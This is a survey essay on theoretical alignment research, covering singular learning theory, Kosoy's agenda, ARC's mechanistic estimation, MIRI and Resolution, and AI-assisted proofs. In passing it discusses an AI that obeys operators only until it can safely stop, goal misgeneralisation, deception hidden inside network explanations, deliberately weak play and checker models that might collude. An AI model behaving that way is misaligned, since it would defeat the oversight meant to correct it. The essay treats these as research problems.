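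NickGabs thinks agent foundations has made little progress because it assumes too little, often only that an AI will maximise some utility function. Someone who tests a training method on current chatbots may assume too much, because later systems could respond differently. The science of deep learning lies between the two, looking for general facts about how neural networks learn. Those facts should still hold for later models as long as developers keep building neural networks.

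The basic methods of building AI have stayed much the same so far. In 2016 Paul Christiano guessed that human-level AI might come from a large neural network with some simple additions, such as memory, trained by reinforcement learning. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls this a good description of AI in 2026 and expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI.

Facts about learning could also bear directly on the sharp left turn. NickGabs cites evidence that networks learn many separate skills, starting with the most useful. If a small set of skills were enough for general intelligence, a network should learn them early, which makes a sudden jump late in training unlikely. NickGabs presents this as a hypothesis that needs more evidence, and it would fail if those skills became useful only after the network had learned many others.

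A commenter guessed that agent foundations researchers would reply that human values have to survive two changes. First, trained networks replace people as the most intelligent beings. Later, those networks build something else, such as a hand-written search program or a system with a completely different learning rule, and a theory of gradient descent wouldn't cover it.

This is a fair point about scope, but agent theory would help with the later change only if its assumptions fitted the new system. The networks that build that system also come first, and if their goals are wrong, they have little reason to give their successors the right ones. NickGabs concedes that a science of deep learning can't specify what goal an AI should have.

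### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, the main mathematical example of this approach, concerns which solution a model settles on as it sees more data. Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment needs a theory of this kind. It compares AI to steam engines, which people first built by tinkering. Once engineers pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, and making them safe required thermodynamics.

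The theory measures a solution's complexity by a number λ, the local learning coefficient. The small changes to a network's parameters that raise the loss by less than ε fill a volume that shrinks like ε^λ as ε shrinks. In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the parameters raises the loss.

The network that judged faces and words had two parameters and an error of ½(1 − a − 3b)². Raising a by 3 and lowering b by 1 leaves the error unchanged, so the data determine only one of the two directions in parameter space, and λ is ½.

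The theory's central approximation is

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss on them, and log is the natural logarithm. F is the free energy, a term borrowed from physics. A Bayesian learner, which gives every parameter setting a probability and updates it with each example, gives a solution a probability roughly proportional to e^(−F), so it prefers the solution with the lowest F.

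Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple one's, but its λ is 10 higher. After n examples, the simple solution has a penalty of 0.001n for its extra errors, and the complex one has a penalty of 10 log n for its extra complexity. These penalties are equal when n/log n = 10,000, or at about 117,000 examples.

| Examples | Cost of extra errors | Cost of extra complexity | Odds |
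|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | 3.7 million to 1 for the simple solution |
| 110,000 | 110 | 116.1 | 440 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | Nearly even |
| 120,000 | 120 | 117.0 | 21 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | 210,000 to 1 for the complex solution |

The approximation omits smaller terms, which could move the switching point by a few thousand examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two costs. A learner could therefore keep one solution through 100,000 examples and replace it with a very different one soon afterwards, even though the kind of data had not changed.

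The formula doesn't refer to goals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case in which the complex solution is the one the developers intended and the simple one is a misaligned shortcut. The intended solution fits the data better, but below the switching point the learner still learns the shortcut. More data would solve this problem.

More data makes things worse if the two solutions agree on every training example. *Patterning* (2026) explains that their losses are then equal, so the learner's preference depends on λ. The odds in favour of the simpler solution grow like the number of examples raised to the power of the difference in λ. If the difference is only ½, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 after a million examples. An AI that obeys its operators and one that obeys them until it can safely stop might be such a pair. Predicting which one the learner would prefer requires knowing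 λ for each, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that λ is generally difficult to calculate exactly and requires a separate analysis for each model.

Most of the theorems are also about Bayesian learners, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. The two can give different results, as the network that judged faces and words shows. All its zero-error solutions have the same loss and the same λ, so the formula gives no reason to prefer any of them. With bold lettering, gradient descent always ended at the same solution, which labels a smiling face with the word "SAD" as sad. A Bayesian learner that began with a standard normal distribution for each parameter would put only about 66% probability on solutions that do this.

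*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a proposal for connecting the two kinds of learning by treating the area around each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. Finding out whether this works for real networks requires experiments.

### Stages of learning in real networks

Researchers estimate λ by randomly disturbing a network's parameters and recording how much the loss rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked these estimates as transformers learned two kinds of task. Changes in λ divided training into stages, most of which coincided with clear changes in what the networks computed and how they behaved. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that small language models learn pairs of words first, then longer phrases, then structures such as nested brackets.

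In a 2025 experiment, Liam Carroll and others trained transformers on a simple statistical task. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising the training tasks. The theory predicts this order. The simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, so the simple solution isn't always the bad one.

Sometimes a network memorises its examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. Researchers call this grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that estimates of λ tracked the start of this late improvement in small networks.

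The result closest to being about goals comes from reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the theory that uses regret in place of loss. Regret here is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. They then trained an agent to find cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and in a random place in the rest.

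The agent began by moving up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left area, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Its regret fell sharply between these stages while the estimate of λ rose.

In the middle stage, the agent made much the same mistake as the one that ran right instead of collecting the coin. It got past this stage because the cheese was often outside the corner. If the cheese had always been in the corner, both policies would have had the same regret, and the theory predicts that training would favour the simpler one however long it lasted. The theory would therefore let researchers predict goal misgeneralisation, at least in a gridworld where they can list the rival policies, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

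In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested the connection between λ and computation in a much larger network, Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They used 154 snapshots from its training to study how it learned to match brackets. They first interfered with parts of the network and observed what changed, to find which parts did the matching. Separately, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in the parameters of each of its 144 components.

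When a component became more important for the task, the predictions usually became more sensitive to its parameters. The typical correlation between the two changes was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole network, though other measurements picked out individual components better. Ji and colleagues also warn that the standard way of estimating λ in a model this large moves each parameter by several times its own size, which changes the predictions the method is supposed to preserve. A change in these measurements doesn't by itself show which computation has changed, so someone monitoring an AI's training this way might learn that it had acquired something new without learning whether it was a skill or a goal.

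### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, who set out a learning-theoretic research agenda in 2018, wants guarantees for agents that start out ignorant, have limited computation and learn from experience. These guarantees are usually limits on regret. The agenda is closer to agent theory than singular learning theory is, because it doesn't start from neural networks.

One obstacle is that most such limits assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors that look identical. One leads to a reward every day and the other to a room with no reward and no exit. Any agent will end up in that room half the time, and it can't learn from the mistake.

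In 2019 Kosoy proved an upper bound on regret for an agent that can sometimes let an adviser choose. The proof assumes that the adviser never walks into a trap and always has at least a small chance of making the best choice. The agent learns from the adviser which actions are safe, and its average loss shrinks towards zero as it becomes more patient. The proof covers finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The result formalises the idea that an AI should ask people when it isn't sure, but human advisers may not recognise the traps in situations that only a very capable AI could bring about.

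Kosoy has also worked on realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. No real agent can have a complete and correct hypothesis about a world that is bigger than itself. With Alexander Appel, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Such a hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

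max over π of (min over P in H of E_P[U | π]),

where U is utility. For example, an agent might know that a left-hand lever pays out between 40% and 50% of the time, and a right-hand lever between 30% and 90%. It pulls the left one, because that guarantees at least 40%. Someone who treated every rate in each range as equally likely would pull the right one, which would then pay out 60% of the time on average.

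In 2024 and 2025 Kosoy and Appel published limits on regret for infra-Bayesian learners in fairly simple problems with repeated choices. The main remaining steps are to find efficient algorithms for hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world, and to connect the theory to systems that developers can build. Infra-Bayesianism removes one of the least realistic assumptions in the theory of ideal agents, but nobody has shown that a large trained network learns this way.

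### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate what a network will do from its parameters, without running it. Christiano, who leads this work, sees it as a backup to existing methods. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that those methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

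Testing a network means running it on a sample of inputs and assuming that other inputs would give similar results. If a network does something catastrophic once in a million inputs, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it. ARC is looking for "mechanistic" estimates instead, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

Suppose an artificial neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. ARC extends the exact calculation to a whole network, though only approximately. It starts with the distribution of values entering a layer, approximates the distribution coming out, and repeats this for the next layer.

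ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that this works better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common type of neural network, with wide layers and random parameters. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare outcomes, where with about as much computation as running N samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%.

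However, a network with random parameters has learned nothing, and training creates relationships between neurons that ARC's method ignores. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the starting case. It still lacks the induction step, which is a way to update the estimate each time training changes the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also lists very deep networks, narrow networks and real-world inputs as open problems.

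ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC studied networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. It could explain why one with ten parameters made a mistake only about once in 13,000 attempts. The largest network it more or less understood had 32 parameters, and it could not explain one with 432. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its parameters, but kept the code private. ARC has had some success with trained networks by a less demanding standard. In *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk, one of its researchers reported that methods using the inner workings of small language models beat simple sampling at estimating how likely rare outputs are.

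If the missing step succeeded, developers could estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe and train it to lower that estimate, even if no catastrophe occurred in training. They would need to watch all of training, because a finished network might be as hard to analyse as deliberately scrambled computer code. The explanation of the network could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, as *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges, so an algorithm would read it instead.

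Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it's very likely that every pattern in a computation has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, is much more pessimistic. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people often wrote the two together. Anyone explaining the network has to take such facts as given, but mustn't do the same with "the model behaves well when asked to", since that could conceal deception. Matolcsi could see no way to distinguish the facts that can be taken as given from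 those that can't.

In 2026, ARC replied that it now aims to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the outside world as given. It prefers the simplest facts that account for the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This approach makes the problem much clearer, but ARC has yet to test it on a network trained on real data.

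A reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment isn't a fact about a computation, since the same action can be helpful or manipulative depending on what people wanted. ARC's tools would estimate the chances of outcomes instead of looking for alignment directly. When another reader asked about chess programs, ARC explained that the tools would never report that a program wasn't trying, but would give it a lower chance of winning the games it chose to play badly. Similarly, they could estimate the chance that investigators would find something terribly wrong after an AI acted. This works only for harm that an investigation would reveal, and someone still has to decide what counts as wrong, which leaves much of the objection unanswered. One of ARC's researchers says the most neglected part of the programme is the question of what to align an AI to.

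### Fit and construction

Theories of learning have one clear advantage over agent theory in fitting AI systems, since researchers can check them against existing networks. The correlation of 0.51 that Ji and colleagues measured isn't impressive, but a much lower figure would have counted against the theory. ARC's failure on 432 parameters is a similarly informative test result.

A theory that fits today's networks might not keep fitting as AI gains abilities. Singular learning theory describes how training data select a solution, so it explains little about an AI that gains abilities while its parameters stay fixed, for example by taking notes and building on its own discoveries. Soares expects much of the gain to happen outside training. ARC's explanation of a network would still apply in that case if the description of the network's inputs covered the new situations. If the AI then built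 a successor of a different kind, both theories could stop applying. ARC accepts this, and describes its agenda as a way to align systems "in the current paradigm", with no promise about what those systems build. Kosoy's theorems could cover such a successor, but like those of agent theory, they depend on assumptions that nobody has confirmed for any powerful AI.

Theories of learning have more to offer than agent theory on how to build an AI with the intended goal, because they address how training puts a goal into a network, which agent theory leaves out. Singular learning theory could help developers choose data that lead the network to learn the intended solution rather than another one. ARC's method, if it worked, could distinguish two networks that behave identically in training, which no score based on training cases can do.

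Both approaches still need someone to specify what the network should do, and agent theory might help with that. For instance, Thornley's condition for shutdown concerns how long an agent runs and whether it gives anything up to run longer. A computer can record both, so ARC's tools could in principle estimate how often a network would violate the condition in situations too rare or too dangerous to test.

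## Can the theory be finished in time to matter?

Agent theory can help with an AI that has outgrown its training only if someone finishes the theory before that happens. In his 2022 survey of alignment plans, Soares guessed that researchers doing work such as Garrabrant's and Kosoy's would need a century, at the pace of the previous decade, to understand minds well enough to align them.

Soares thought the work might go faster if an early breakthrough led to others or if more people joined. He counted three to six people doing this kind of work, and thought that if there were fifty, one of them might find the idea that made the rest possible. If progress rose in proportion to the number of people, fifty researchers would need 6 to 12 years instead of the century he estimated. Soares didn't make this calculation, and research seldom scales so neatly, but it shows how much his estimate depends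 on how few people were working on the problem. He called the problem "normally hard" and attributed the slow progress more to neglect than to difficulty.

Other guesses vary widely. *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* set a rough deadline of 2030 for solving alignment through agent foundations, with solid intermediate results due by the end of 2025. In 2025, however, Altair still thought the field hadn't settled which mathematical objects to study. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that alignment research as a whole, most of which isn't agent theory, is 10–20% complete and not on track to finish before superintelligence.

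### MIRI changes course

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations was the institute's main focus for only about four years, from 2013 to 2017. MIRI then moved to a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". The agent foundations team carried on, but MIRI did not try to expand it in 2021 or 2022.

MIRI said in the update that it would probably now prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so it wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In autumn 2023, it had asked most of its researchers how many years away they thought artificial general intelligence was. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. One researcher said 52 years, but even that is long before the end of Soares's century.

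In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks useful to regulators.

A commenter on the update thought people might solve alignment, or at least clear up much of their confusion, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 19th century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Einstein gave up that assumption and made rapid progress. This is a good reason not to assume that another slow decade will follow the last, but it doesn't show that the breakthrough will come in the next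 ten years.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but AI was advancing so fast that they increasingly doubted the team's work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the group as an independent project with separate funding, but decided against it. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for more than a month and had no new funding.

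MIRI's new plan would create more time for theory. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI hoped for agreements that would stop frontier AI long enough to find a realistic way forward. A reader of its June newsletter therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't support research that people would need during such a pause. The reply was that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations. Soares and Yudkowsky also wanted to use the time differently. According to the January update, they thought people should first enhance human intelligence and then let the smarter people work out alignment.

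### Who continued the work

Several former MIRI researchers are working together again at Resolution. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) lists five members: Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They are continuing MIRI's programme with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory, and they plan to hire more. Altair, Kosoy, Wentworth and others have carried on elsewhere.

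In 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group working on singular learning theory, launched a nonprofit called Resolution. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power.

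According to Ngo, the same funder gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017. The new grant is more than 40 times larger, but it also has to pay for singular learning theory, methods of supervising AI and other research, so agent foundations will get only part of it.

Despite the funding, Gillen writes that the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Gillen generally prioritizes delaying superintelligence over technical research.

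### Is there a simple theory to find?

Ngo thinks the field gave up on conceptual progress too early. In his 2026 retrospective, he argues that researchers once treated alignment as a hard scientific problem but drifted into gradually improving existing systems. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to follow progress there was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. Ngo blames the drift partly on funders who followed prestige, noting that in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI. He wants theories that hold far beyond the observations they came from, as Newton's did.

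He admits that he now works on agent foundations and could seem to be promoting his own field, though he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. His account shows how little money the theory got, but it doesn't show that more money would have produced results.

One reader replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. The reader argued that any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions, and that even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant. Ngo answered that people could have made the same objection about motion before Newton, life before Darwin and mathematical reasoning before Turing. He argued that a subject looks messy to people who don't understand it, whether or not a simple theory exists. He acknowledged that some fields may not have a simple theory.

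That is a strong reply to anyone who is sure no simple theory exists, but a simple theory can still take a very long time to find. Ngo traces one of his examples, the theory of rational choice, from Pascal and Fermat to von Neumann. Pascal and Fermat worked out the basics of probability in 1654, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem 290 years later.

Another reader argued that scientists often need the machines before they can develop the theory. Commercial steam engines, for example, came more than a century before thermodynamics. Someone else objected that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, so some of the science came first. If the study of agents develops the same way, researchers might get useful pieces of the theory early but need to observe very capable AI to complete it. By then a sharp left turn might already have happened.

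### Proofs and definitions

Soares's century assumed progress at the rate people had managed so far. In 2026 AI began solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades:

- By July, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify.
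- In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every method of solving a certain logic problem must become exponentially slower as the problem grows. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the result came with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean.
- In November, a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean certified the proof and human experts understood it.

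In each case, mathematicians had stated the problem precisely years earlier. An AI system could try many approaches and discard those that failed, because there was a definite way to tell whether it had succeeded. Researchers in agent foundations often don't have a precise statement to prove, because they are still looking for the right definitions.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI to prove that every capable machine has a goal. If "has a goal" means that the machine's behaviour maximises some utility function, the AI can prove it in a few lines, since even Shah's twitching robot meets that definition. The proof would pass a computer check, but nobody could use it to predict what any particular machine would do.

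Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It predicts that theory will make automated research easier, because proofs help separate real progress from apparent progress. But it says AI systems can't yet judge which theorems are worth proving as well as the best human researchers can.

The LessWrong discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* began in March 2026. In it, a colleague of David Lorell, who works on natural latents, wrote that Lorell tried to hand a task to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful for finding known facts, and could occasionally combine a few into a proof that was technical but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", and their answers sounded relevant but made no sense. When someone asked about newer models, the reply was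 that it was too early to tell.

### AI and natural latents

Lorell later got much more from AI systems. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) describes a theorem that he and Wentworth thought they had proved until Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake. After about a month of work with AI systems, Lorell had a proof that Lean accepted.

The theorem concerns two versions of a natural latent. In the strict version, described earlier, either observable alone determines the latent's value. The looser version requires only that both observables give the same information about the latent, so its value can remain uncertain. Lorell proved that if some variable V approximately meets the looser conditions, then some variable Γ, calculated from the observables X and Y, approximately meets the strict ones:

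I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)].

The left side adds up Γ's errors in bits. The first term measures how much information X and Y still share once you know Γ, and the other two measure how uncertain Γ is if you see only X or only Y. The right side adds up the corresponding errors for V. The same constant C works for every X and Y with finitely many values.

Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771. If V's errors add up to 0.001 bits, this guarantees only that Γ's errors total at most about 1.8 bits, which is more than the uncertainty in a coin toss. Readers used AI to improve the proof and brought C below 7, which lowers the guaranteed limit to less than 0.007 bits. They also showed that C must be more than 2.

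This helped with a problem that people in the field had tried and failed to solve, but it hasn't taught them much. Lorell thought the proof was too ugly to write out in prose, hadn't studied its details closely, and had no idea why the problem was so hard. A reader who had used a lot of computing power on the problem didn't think the result was particularly important to the wider research on natural concepts.

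It is also easy to prove the wrong thing. Another reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, checked the formal definitions and was happy with them. The reader then noticed that the proof covered latents that can be worked out from all but one of the observables, when it was meant to cover latents that can be worked out from any single observable. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid. The reader later added the intended version.

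AI did help choose between possible theorems. A reader wanted a stronger result, in which X and Y would share no more information given Γ than given V, and C would limit only the remaining errors, but Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is sometimes wrong, and let V reveal X 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Γ's remaining errors are then at least 100 times as large as V's. This ratio grows without limit as V is blank more often, so no constant C can work. Claude also suggested other versions that might be true, though the reader was already considering a weaker one.

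*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), an October post from a project that Ngo mentored, also presents theory developed with AI, which helped substantially with the mathematics. It studies agents that may not trust their future selves to carry out a threat, a subject close to Demski and colleagues' work on trust. The post still leaves open what "coherence" means for such an agent and offers only a tentative definition of how the agent's different selves coordinate.

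### Will AI help soon enough?

How much time AI can save depends on how much of the work is proofs. Suppose AI makes every proof in Soares's century of research instant, but people choose definitions as slowly as before. The research would still take 30 years if choosing definitions is 30% of the work, and 70 years if it is 70%. Quick counterexamples would save more time, because a researcher could abandon a bad definition in a day instead of working on it for months. But AI would probably have to propose good definitions too to reduce the century to a few years.

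In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If this continues, AI may prove theorems about agents much faster than anyone can decide which theorems matter. An AI that was bad at open-ended tasks might be less able to take control from people, which would leave more time to finish the theory. But it could do great harm through tasks whose results it can easily check, such as breaking into computers.

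In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Those tasks would presumably include choosing definitions, so AI might be able to finish the theory within a couple of years. But people might need the theory to align the first AI that could finish it.

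Resolution recognises this problem. It argues that an AI that can match people at everything can also do alignment research, though perhaps not before it becomes misaligned. It adds that even if the AI systems aren't working against their users, automated research may not succeed in time, because errors of judgement can be very hard to catch.

Asking an AI to judge the theory meant to align it is also circular. People would have much less need for the theory if they had good reason to trust the AI's judgement about what they want, and without that reason its approval would be weak evidence. Lean can check an AI's proofs, but people still have to judge the definitions, which are usually much shorter. In Lorell's case, someone had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and then confirmed that the AI's proof established that version too. This check was possible only because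 people already knew which statement they wanted to prove.

A second AI could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes. One reader had two AI models look for flaws in Lorell's proof and joked that the models could be conspiring. Another reader replied that they wouldn't need to, because a model that reads another model's text might start reasoning the same way.
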